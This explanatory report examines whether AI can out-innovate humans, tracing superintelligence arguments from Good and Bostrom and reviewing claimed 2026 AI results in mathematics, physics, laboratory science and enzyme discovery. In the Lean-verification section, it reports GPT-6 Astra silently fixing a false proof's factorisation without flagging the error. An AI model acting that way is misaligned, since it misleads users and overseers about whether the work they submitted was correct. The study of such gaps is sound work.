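# Could artificial intelligence out-innovate humans in science, engineering and space settlement?

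## What does it mean for a machine to out-innovate humans?

An intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains is usually called a superintelligence. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, computer scientists and writers on the long-term future have argued since the 1960s about what it would do. Many of them expect it to take over invention from humans and produce discoveries and machines that people could not produce for centuries, if ever. The predicted results often include starships and settlements on other worlds.

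This matters because many estimates of how much the far future could contain assume that somebody leaves the planet. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a civilisation with the matter and energy that space colonisation might bring within reach could run at least 10^85 computational operations, the equivalent of 10^58 human lives in software. Nearly all of that would be lost if nobody could settle space. A common answer to how humans would manage it is that a superintelligence would work it out.

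Creativity means producing ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. A random string of letters is not creative just because it is new, nor is a correct sum just because it is valuable. Innovation means developing a new idea until it works, whether the result is a proved theorem, a tested theory or a working device. In mathematics, getting from a creative idea to an innovation can be quick because a correct proof is already the finished product. In rocketry, it can take decades of ground testing and a government's budget.

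### The last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, predicted explosive development in science before he made his more famous claim about machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the cost, one with that of a human baby, and then, for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton and better". They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Science would then develop far faster than it ever had, and his guess for the date was 1978. He expected medicine to leap ahead month by month, with human scientists perhaps reduced to onlookers.

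Good hedged more than his reputation suggests. He allowed that machines might hit a ceiling, and turn out translations, music and poetry at great speed that gifted people would find uninspired. He thought the odds were against a ceiling, but if there was one, he put his hope in specially bred human geniuses. It is an alarming proposal and also a telling one, since on either branch the thing he wanted more of was intelligence. An editor of the volume added a doubt after the essay: some problems might be so intractable that even an excellent artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them, and human scientists might pick up clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. (The editor had psychical research in mind, which has not helped the point to travel.)

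Three years later, Good (1965) gave the now widely quoted version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, its successors could do the same, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept that condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but the philosopher David Chalmers omitted it when he restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010).

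Good's premises imply only a series of ever better machine designs. To conclude that human invention would end, one must also assume that inventing is entirely intellectual. That is doubtful for innovation in the sense above, since somebody has to cast the parts and run the test. Good also used the word "need", so in that sentence he claimed only that people could stop inventing, not that the machine would find things people never could.

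*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) brings spaceflight into the discussion. It defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best humans at almost everything, and lists "scientific creativity" as its first example, before wisdom and social skill. A superintelligence would therefore be more creative than human scientists by definition. The open questions are whether such an intellect can exist and what its creativity would achieve.

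His answer to the second was that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology that people can currently foresee, along with many that they cannot. The main one was mature molecular manufacturing, which builds objects by precisely controlling individual molecules. He expected it to lead to very powerful computers, an end to ageing and disease, the uploading of human minds, the revival of people in cryonic storage, and "space travel and von Neumann probes", spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination.

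In this paper, space travel is an application of molecular manufacturing, which a superintelligence would have to develop first. The claim could fail at either step, because a superintelligence might not get molecular manufacturing to work, or molecular manufacturing might not be enough to build a starship. Bostrom did not argue for either step at length. He cited the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and fairly described his own paper as a cartoonish sketch.

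A few years later, Bostrom (2009) stated the most important premise more plainly. In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's annual question and not the later book of the same name, he suggested that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". If so, a large increase in brain power should speed up nearly everything, but it might not if something else sets the rate.

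### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In the 2014 book Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom argues that this is possible partly because electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. A mind would not necessarily speed up by the same factor, but if it did, the outside world would seem to have almost stopped, and a chemical reaction that takes an hour would feel like a wait of more than 1,100 years.

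A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. The definition on the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, requires that the whole vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Such a system does best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves with more members or better organisation. This loosens Bostrom's earlier position somewhat. In 2003 he denied that the scientific community is a superintelligence, partly because it is not integrated enough to count as an intellect (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it) and partly because it does many things worse than a single person.

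Another kind, quality superintelligence, can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, whether or not it is better at the things humans already do. An analogy with other animals supports this idea, since chimpanzees would not develop algebra even if they had more time or there were more of them.

Bostrom also argued that the forms differ in what they can do directly, since a very fast mind and a very large group of minds suit different jobs. He thought they could all achieve the same things indirectly, because any one of them could eventually build the others. If he is right, which form arrives first matters little for distant outcomes such as space settlement, but the differences between the forms matter a lot for what machines can discover in a given year.

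### Four claims that sound like one

Someone who predicts that AI will out-innovate humans may mean that it will innovate faster, more, or better, or that it will find things humans never could. Writers switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, but each claim needs its own evidence.

"Faster" means that the machine reaches a result that people would also have reached, but sooner. Measuring this requires a decent estimate of how long people would have taken. The machine's time must also be counted until the result works, because stopping when the idea appears makes the machine look faster than it is. The best-known argument for runaway speed, which Chalmers quotes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, leaves out part of that time. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, as the designers experience time, and that the designers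 are AIs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers adds that physics rules out the infinite ending, though he thinks speed might still go far beyond the human level. The sum also counts only the time designers spend working and includes no fixed delay for building a chip factory.

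Speed may not be a kind of intelligence. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) made this objection to Bostrom in a lecture, *Danger Ahead With AI*. He pointed out that engineers can always get more raw speed by adding parallel hardware, whereas recognising patterns depends on a large memory with good indexing and retrieval. Chalmers partly agrees, treating speed and intelligence as conceptually independent. These points don't weaken the claim that AI will innovate faster, but they do mean that evidence of speed is not evidence for the bolder claims.

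An AI could produce more than a person without being quicker on any single problem, because copying software costs almost nothing once the hardware exists. Human population growth is a rough precedent. In the opening chapter of his 2014 book, Bostrom describes how populations grew after people adopted agriculture and observes that "more people meant more ideas". The natural evidence is a count of innovations finished over a fixed period in a field where both people and machines work.

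Counting innovations misses both their importance and their difficulty. A physicist commenting under *Superintelligence 5* gave an example from research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Konstantin Novoselov and Andre Geim, who won a Nobel prize for their work on it, made some graphene, put it on a substrate, attached a few wires and took measurements at low temperature. Some years later, the clearest path to a publishable paper in the same area was to make an enormous flawless sheet, lay boron nitride on it, add a second sheet of graphene without causing a short circuit, wire up the sandwich at exact positions and then destroy the substrate underneath. A count would treat the two papers as equal, even though the earlier one was far more important and the later one far harder to do. An AI that produced ten thousand correct but minor results would beat humans on such a count,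 but people would reasonably disagree about whether it had out-innovated them.

"Better" refers to the quality of the best results. *Superintelligence 5* compares a baker who bakes a cake faster, or bakes more cakes, with one who bakes better cakes. A device can be built and measured against the best human design. For a theorem or a theory, it would help to have specialists judge the work without knowing who or what produced it. In both cases the comparison has to be with the best people in the field, preferably using the same computers. There is no agreed scale for quality. Ten times the speed or ten times as many researchers is easy to define, but according to the reading-group notes, it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of an intellect.

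The boldest claim is that AI will find what humans never could, and a first discovery does little to support it. If a machine solves a problem that had been open for fifty years, a person might still have solved it a year later. Stronger evidence might be a proof that the best specialists cannot follow even after years of study, or a working design from a space of possibilities so large, and with so few clues about where to look, that no plausible amount of human effort would have found it. A person with unlimited paper, patience and lifespan could carry out by hand any computation that a computer can, so very little that a computer finds is beyond humans in principle. The interesting version of the claim is about what humans could do in practice, as is Bostrom's concept of quality superintelligence.

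Space settlement may not require AI to invent things that humans never would. If human engineers would eventually design a good starship anyway, an AI that is merely faster or more numerous would bring the date forward, and that could be enough for most of what writers on the long-term future want. The stronger claim is essential only if crossing interstellar space depends on an idea that people would always miss.

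### What physics permits and what people can build

Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation has nearly every capability that physical law allows. Bostrom has conjectured that civilisations reach it by default. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, humans or their successors will eventually obtain "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics", provided that scientific and technological effort does not cease. The conjecture doesn't include a date, but according to the superintelligence argument, technological maturity will come soon.

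The usual way to estimate what a mature civilisation could do is exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and could plausibly be built, before anyone can build it. Drexler's work on molecular manufacturing is the standard example, and Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have since applied the approach to settling other galaxies. The method uses only established physical laws and leaves wide safety margins, so if a design holds up, future engineers should be able to do at least that well. It is much less informative about how to make the parts, in what order, or at what cost.

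The artificial satellite shows how long it can take to get from knowing that something is physically possible to building it. In the 1680s Isaac Newton worked out that a projectile fired fast enough from a very high mountain would circle the Earth instead of falling back to it, but nobody knew how to reach that speed. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen could do it. This was exploratory engineering before the term existed. His outline was right, though he had no means of building the engine. Sputnik reached orbit in 1957 on a rocket that burned kerosene instead of hydrogen.

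Even the pen-and-paper stage of rocketry depended on laboratory work. A superintelligence in Newton's day might have worked out the principle of the rocket, but chemists had not yet identified oxygen, and James Dewar first liquefied hydrogen in 1898, only five years before Tsiolkovsky's paper. In the fifty-four years after 1903, people developed pumps, combustion chambers and guidance systems, built factories and persuaded governments to pay. People in this debate disagree about how much of that time was due to a shortage of good thinking.

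Their positions fall roughly into three camps. Bostrom and others expect superintelligence to bring technological maturity quickly, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade. A second camp accepts that machines may come to think far better than people, but expects experiments, construction and capital to limit how fast technology advances. A third denies that a lack of intelligence is the main constraint. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, for example, objected in a review of Bostrom's book that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

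## What have AI systems discovered in mathematics and theoretical physics?

Mathematics and the more formal parts of theoretical physics are the easiest places to test whether AI can innovate, because nobody has to build anything to check a result. By late November 2026, computers had checked AI-written proofs that apparently settle two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and half of another. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose the seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. The proofs put out of date an argument that researchers could still make in print in April 2026, that no AI system had made an accepted discovery on its own outside narrow search, in which a program searches candidates of a kind that people specified in advance. It is harder to say how much the AI systems did on their own, and this differs from case to case.

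### The Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI announced the first of these proofs on September 8. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids and which engineers use to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For an incompressible fluid, in convenient units, they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is the pressure and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The term Δu represents viscosity, which evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parts of the fluid. The difficulty comes from (u·∇)u, which describes how the fluid carries its own motion along. Because u appears in it twice, small swirls can strengthen themselves.

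In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a blow-up, in which the speed becomes infinite somewhere in the fluid after a finite time. Real water cannot do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

The official problem statement, by the Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman, allows four answers. Statements A and B say that smooth flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D say that flows can break down in those same two settings, but they allow a smooth outside force. A proof of any one of the four settles the prize problem. A and C could both be true, because flows might break down under some smooth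 outside forces but never without one.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's system proved statements C and D of the official problem, which say that smooth solutions to the equations can break down. In the paper's example, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite even though its energy stays finite.

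Even with a force allowed, finding a valid blow-up is hard, because the force must stay smooth up to and through the moment the velocity blows up. It is easy to write down a velocity field that blows up, substitute it into the left-hand side of the equation and calculate the force it needs, but that force usually becomes infinite too, so the example proves nothing.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since rewritten the argument for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) starts with a vortex that collapses towards a point as the time t approaches 1. Its radius shrinks in proportion to a scale λ, which equals √(1−t) in the middle of the vortex. Its length shrinks in proportion to λ^(1−δ) and its speed grows like λ^(−1−δ), where δ is a positive number less than 1/200. The vortex therefore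 gets thinner slightly faster than it gets shorter, which is why OpenAI compared it to spaghetti. The energy can stay finite under these scalings because the energy in the core is roughly the speed squared times the volume, or λ^(−2−2δ) × λ^(3−δ) = λ^(1−3δ), which shrinks to zero even as the speed goes to infinity.

On its own, the vortex would still need an infinite force in a ring-shaped region around its core. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how to remove this force by adding pulses, which are short bursts of rapid oscillation. The velocity in a pulse averages to about zero. But (u·∇)u multiplies velocity by velocity, and the square of an oscillation does not average to zero, so the pulses carry a net flow of momentum. With the right strengths and directions, this flow replaces the infinite force. The vortex's own shear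 amplifies each pulse, and then viscosity damps it. The pulses create new errors, but each round of corrections makes the errors smaller, and after infinitely many rounds the remaining force is smooth.

### Four days and about a hundred agent-years

OpenAI's staff chose this problem for the system. The company had been training a new internal model since August 28, and on September 1 its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They gave the model all the open ones. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

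Staff assigned the work to groups of agents, which are copies of an AI model that pursue a task over many steps. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D. Staff also set easier problems, including the same blow-up question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

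The staff then made several decisions that probably mattered a lot. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had this kind of guidance and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to produce a version that a computer could check.

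OpenAI says the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. This is an upper limit, because The Pioneer reports that the effort grew from roughly 100 agents to 10,000. A mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work 880,000 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) on Navier–Stokes, or at least 100,000 words per agent per hour.

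Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes executives who put the cost in the "millions of dollars". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) uses OpenAI's public prices to estimate a cost of $6–10 million for Navier–Stokes and $15–20 million for the whole effort. OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

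This is strong evidence that AI can innovate faster than people, but much weaker evidence that it can find things people would have missed. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone in the field expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. If he is right, the agents may have brought the result forward by a few years, or possibly a few months.

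### Who had the idea?

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already close, having worked for nearly a year on related equations using both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a blow-up result for the Euler equations with a smooth external force.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). He also told NPR that the company had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI accepts that the rumour that prompted its effort turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its staff or agents saw any of their work before they published it, and it recognises their priority on the forced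 Euler problem.

The two sides' drafts are harder to judge because the pair had kept some of theirs in Codex. On September 8, OpenAI said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had ruled this out. Buckmaster still thinks the circumstantial evidence is against the company.

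A leak of drafts into the training data would be the most damaging possibility for judging what AI can discover. But even a vague rumour is useful, because OpenAI's staff learned from it that this was a good week to spend millions of dollars on famous open problems.

The broad approach came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing blow-ups with an outside force, and Howlett reports that both teams' methods derive from theirs. But the agents do seem to have added something substantial. In the earlier constructions, as Lei and Ren describe them, mathematicians add ever finer layers of oscillation to a flow they have already built. The pulses in OpenAI's proof instead supply the momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks.

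*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) describes in more detail how the work was divided for one of the smaller results, on fluid moving through a porous material. The researchers used Claude to pick out the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's proof and reproduce the argument. Claude then generated a proof of the new result that was correct in outline but too complicated. The researchers simplified it, using many ideas of their own.

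### A proof that taught mathematicians little

The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics and stressed that it came from mathematicians and AI models working together. Most complaints were about the 166-page manuscript. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR. He uses AI in his own research and believes the proof is correct, but the manuscript doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

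On September 11, Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard thinks people wanted to understand why fluids behave as they do, as well as to have the answer. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group on mathematics that includes Hairer. The group will help review and publish results, but it has no say in how fast the company pursues them.

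This complaint is partly about whether innovation should be measured by true theorems or by ideas that other mathematicians can use on the next problem. The agents delivered a true theorem, but by September they had delivered few such ideas, and Lei and Ren's work is an attempt to supply the rest. Their two papers run to about 280 pages, more than the original. They claim no original mathematical contribution, but they added a new linear model that explains the inner core of the vortex more clearly, and they cut some intermediate steps. The two specialists needed about eleven weeks to make the proof readable to their colleagues, which suggests that it was badly written rather than beyond human comprehension.

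The Clay institute has not yet given an official verdict. It said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance, so a decision before late 2028 looks impossible. The best independent evidence on the written argument is probably from Lei and Ren, who call the argument "a major advance", although they wrote an exposition and not a referee's report.

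### What a computer check establishes

Mathematicians accepted the result quickly because OpenAI also released it in Lean, a programming language for formal verification, in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A person who trusts Lean needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, estimated that formalising this proof by hand would take 132,800 person-hours, or about 66 working years. A reader replied that OpenAI's 17-hour run had used $1–2 million of computing, perhaps a tenth of what the human labour would have cost. Neither figure is solid, but even if both are off by a factor of several, formalisation that would have taken decades of human work can now be done in days. Formalisation had hardly begun in this area of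 mathematics. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) lists the few main theorems on such equations that now exist in Lean. Scott Armstrong and Julia Kempe believe that their entry was the first major theorem of the modern theory to be formalised.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean certifies the proof written in Lean, which may not be the proof in the paper. Their school-level example uses the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the error. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could have concluded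 that the original argument was correct.

The same thing happened with Navier–Stokes, on a larger scale. In one lemma of OpenAI's paper, controlling a certain function requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five. That difference looks harmless, since the functions involved are smooth and can be differentiated any number of times. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound on the pressure by a substantially different argument.

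Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they conclude that the paper needs ordinary peer review. They also prove that no general method can translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no algorithm can answer. OpenAI replied, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

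### Hundreds of manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI released 722 of the model's manuscripts on October 6, less than six weeks after training began, in a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. The Next Web reported that the manuscripts include a new result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

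This is the best evidence so far that AI can innovate more than people, if innovation is measured by quantity. A mathematician who writes five papers a year would need over 140 years to write 722. But specialists will need a long time to work out how many of the 722 papers matter.

Three bigger claims followed on October 26, and two of them bear on whether AI can do better work than people. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room an infinitely thin needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI said its model had proved it in any number. The three-dimensional case was part of the work for which Hong Wang won a Fields Medal this year, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *2026 fields medals* (2026), so the claim allows a rare direct comparison with the best people in the field.

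The other was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a particular problem in logic. Computer scientists had long assumed that the hypothesis was true. If the disproof holds up, it would be better evidence of originality than a proof that everyone expected, because most specialists were not looking for it. OpenAI released the output for both results so that experts could start checking them.

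The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, where a person clearly led the work. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is that all the zeros of a formula called the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from its expected value. On November 20, Alpöge posted a four-page note in which he said that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

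Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, 2026). Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

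The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge puts the written version, which he has not released, at more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a working day, reading it would take about 20 years. Nobody has read it all, so confidence in the proof depends on the computer check and on whether the code states the right theorem. The organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its shared mathematics library examined both. On November 21 they certified that the statement and the proof are correct, Hindustan Times reports. The difficulty of reading this proof is much more troubling than that of the 166 pages in September, which two people could rewrite in a couple of months.

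Also on November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims to prove a Navier–Stokes blow-up can occur with no outside force. If correct, it would close the gap left by OpenAI's proof. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that they have not released, so nobody else can yet check the whole argument.

### Gluons, gravitons and Yang–Mills theory

In theoretical physics, the case with the clearest division of labour is older and much smaller. It appeared in February 2026 in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, by Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely a given collision is, and "tree" refers to the simplest level of that calculation. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending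 on how its spin is oriented relative to its motion.

Textbooks say that the tree amplitude is zero when one gluon has negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity. The physicists noticed that the usual argument relies on the gluons moving in generic directions. It fails if their momenta line up in a special way, which is possible only with complex-valued momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions.

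The physicists calculated the amplitudes in this special case by hand for up to six gluons, and got long, complicated expressions that grow rapidly with the number of gluons. They gave these to GPT-5.2 Pro, which simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a short formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. Finally, the physicists confirmed by hand that the formula satisfies a standard recursion, which builds amplitudes up from those with fewer particles, and that it behaves correctly as the energy of one gluon goes to zero.

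People chose this problem and found the gap in the textbook argument, which was arguably the most creative step. The models replaced what might have been weeks or months of algebra and guesswork, so the case is mainly evidence that AI makes innovation faster. The group soon published a sequel on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, again with help from GPT-5.2 Pro, which suggests the method was more than a lucky guess about one formula.

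OpenAI's third claim from October 26 is far larger. The company said that a model had proved the first half of the Millennium problem about Yang–Mills theory, the set of equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. This half asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object, with no simplifying approximations. The second half, the mass gap, asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to examine the result.

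On November 10 they said they were satisfied, after checking, that the Lean version of the proof states the right problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They have published that version, which is about a million lines long, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

That proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious showstoppers but was very complicated, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On his account, the programme needed more people of Balaban's ability, and a large group of agents provides something close to that.

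Like the amplitude papers, the existence proof works out the consequences of equations that physicists already had, and none of these results is a new physical theory. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work. He thinks a proof of the mass gap could do more, because it might help explain why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons. Nobody has left a half-finished programme like Balaban's for that problem, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", though he admits this could end up sounding foolish.

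## What have AI systems contributed to laboratory science and engineering design?

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but someone has to grow yeast to find out whether a gene makes a certain enzyme, or fire a rocket engine to find out whether it will melt. These tests take time and money, and a botched experiment or careless measurement can lead researchers to reject a good idea or accept a bad one.

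### The closed loop

Experimental science is a loop in which a scientist forms a hypothesis, works out what it predicts, does an experiment, interprets the result and revises the hypothesis. Computer programs have handled single steps since the 1960s. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) writes that Adam, a robot he built, was the first machine to complete the whole loop and discover something new.

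Adam studied baker's yeast. Biochemists knew of reactions in yeast whose enzymes they could not match to any gene. Adam stored what they did know in formal logic, listed the genes that might be responsible and gave each candidate a probability. It then chose experiments whose results would depend on which gene was responsible. If gene A makes the enzyme, for example, removing gene A should change how the yeast grows on certain nutrients, but removing gene B should not. Adam's robotics grew the strains and measured their growth, and its software updated the probabilities and picked the next experiment. King's team published the results in 2009, after confirming Adam's conclusions by hand.

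His next robot, Eve, screened chemicals for early drug discovery. It relied less on explicit rival hypotheses and more on a statistical model that predicted which compounds were likely to work. Eve updated the model after each batch of tests. King credits Eve with the basic design of what people now call self-driving laboratories. Later ones have engineered proteins, tuned catalysts and made inorganic materials.

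People still make many of the decisions in these laboratories. King grades autonomy from 0 to 5 by how much humans intervene. At level 3, a system chooses and runs its own experiments, but people set the question and the permitted actions. At level 5, it would also pick important problems and invent new concepts and methods. King thinks that no existing system has the breadth or open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and that current ones rarely invent instruments or decide which problems matter. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, writes that the human role can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. His view differs from King's less than it seems to, because setting the objective is a large part of science.

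Language models have improved the thinking parts of research much more than the physical parts. Robin, a group of AI agents from the research organisation FutureHouse, searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and experiments, and analyses the data. It suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a treatment for a common form of age-related blindness, but people ran the laboratory experiments.

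A 2026 project at the biotechnology company BigHat Biosciences came closer to automating the full cycle of design and testing. The company connected Anthropic's model Claude to the data system of its automated laboratory and asked it to improve two antibody fragments. Claude proposed changes, and the laboratory made and tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks, according to Inc. Russia. Several variants bound their target more than ten times as tightly as the originals. These are measured improvements, but people chose the starting molecules, and the variants are still far from being medicines.

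The success of such designs varies widely between problems. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets, with little human help after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the success rate ranged from 0% for one target to 90% for another. Testing only the easiest target would have greatly overstated the models' ability.

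### An enzyme system that somebody already knew

The most disputed biological discovery of 2026 concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Laboratories use them routinely, and some bacteria use them to detect viruses. On September 23, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had autonomously discovered a new system built around one of these enzymes.

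Anthropic's biologists gave AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and asked them to find interesting new ones in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. In 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, the agents picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20. An agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences near one of the genes, in a virus that infects bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe repeats of about 200 DNA letters each, along with a partner gene, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They named the enzymes ARTs, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The repeats attracted a lot of attention because biologists also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind modern gene editing, as an odd repeat in DNA.

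The agent found the repeats by reading the raw DNA. Standard software sorts genes by features that people have listed in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to list. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tested seven of its models on the same sequences. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the models had the DNA in files, along with analysis tools, the rate fell as low as 32% for one of them. In 39% of its attempts, that model never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain two repeats.

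The discovery was also lucky. Anthropic ran the search ten more times with the same instructions, and none of those runs found the repeats. One success in eleven runs is too few to estimate a success rate, but it suggests that anyone relying on this method should expect to repeat the search many times. At 21.5 hours each, eleven runs take about ten days, which is still less than the weeks to months that Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need for a single analysis of this kind.

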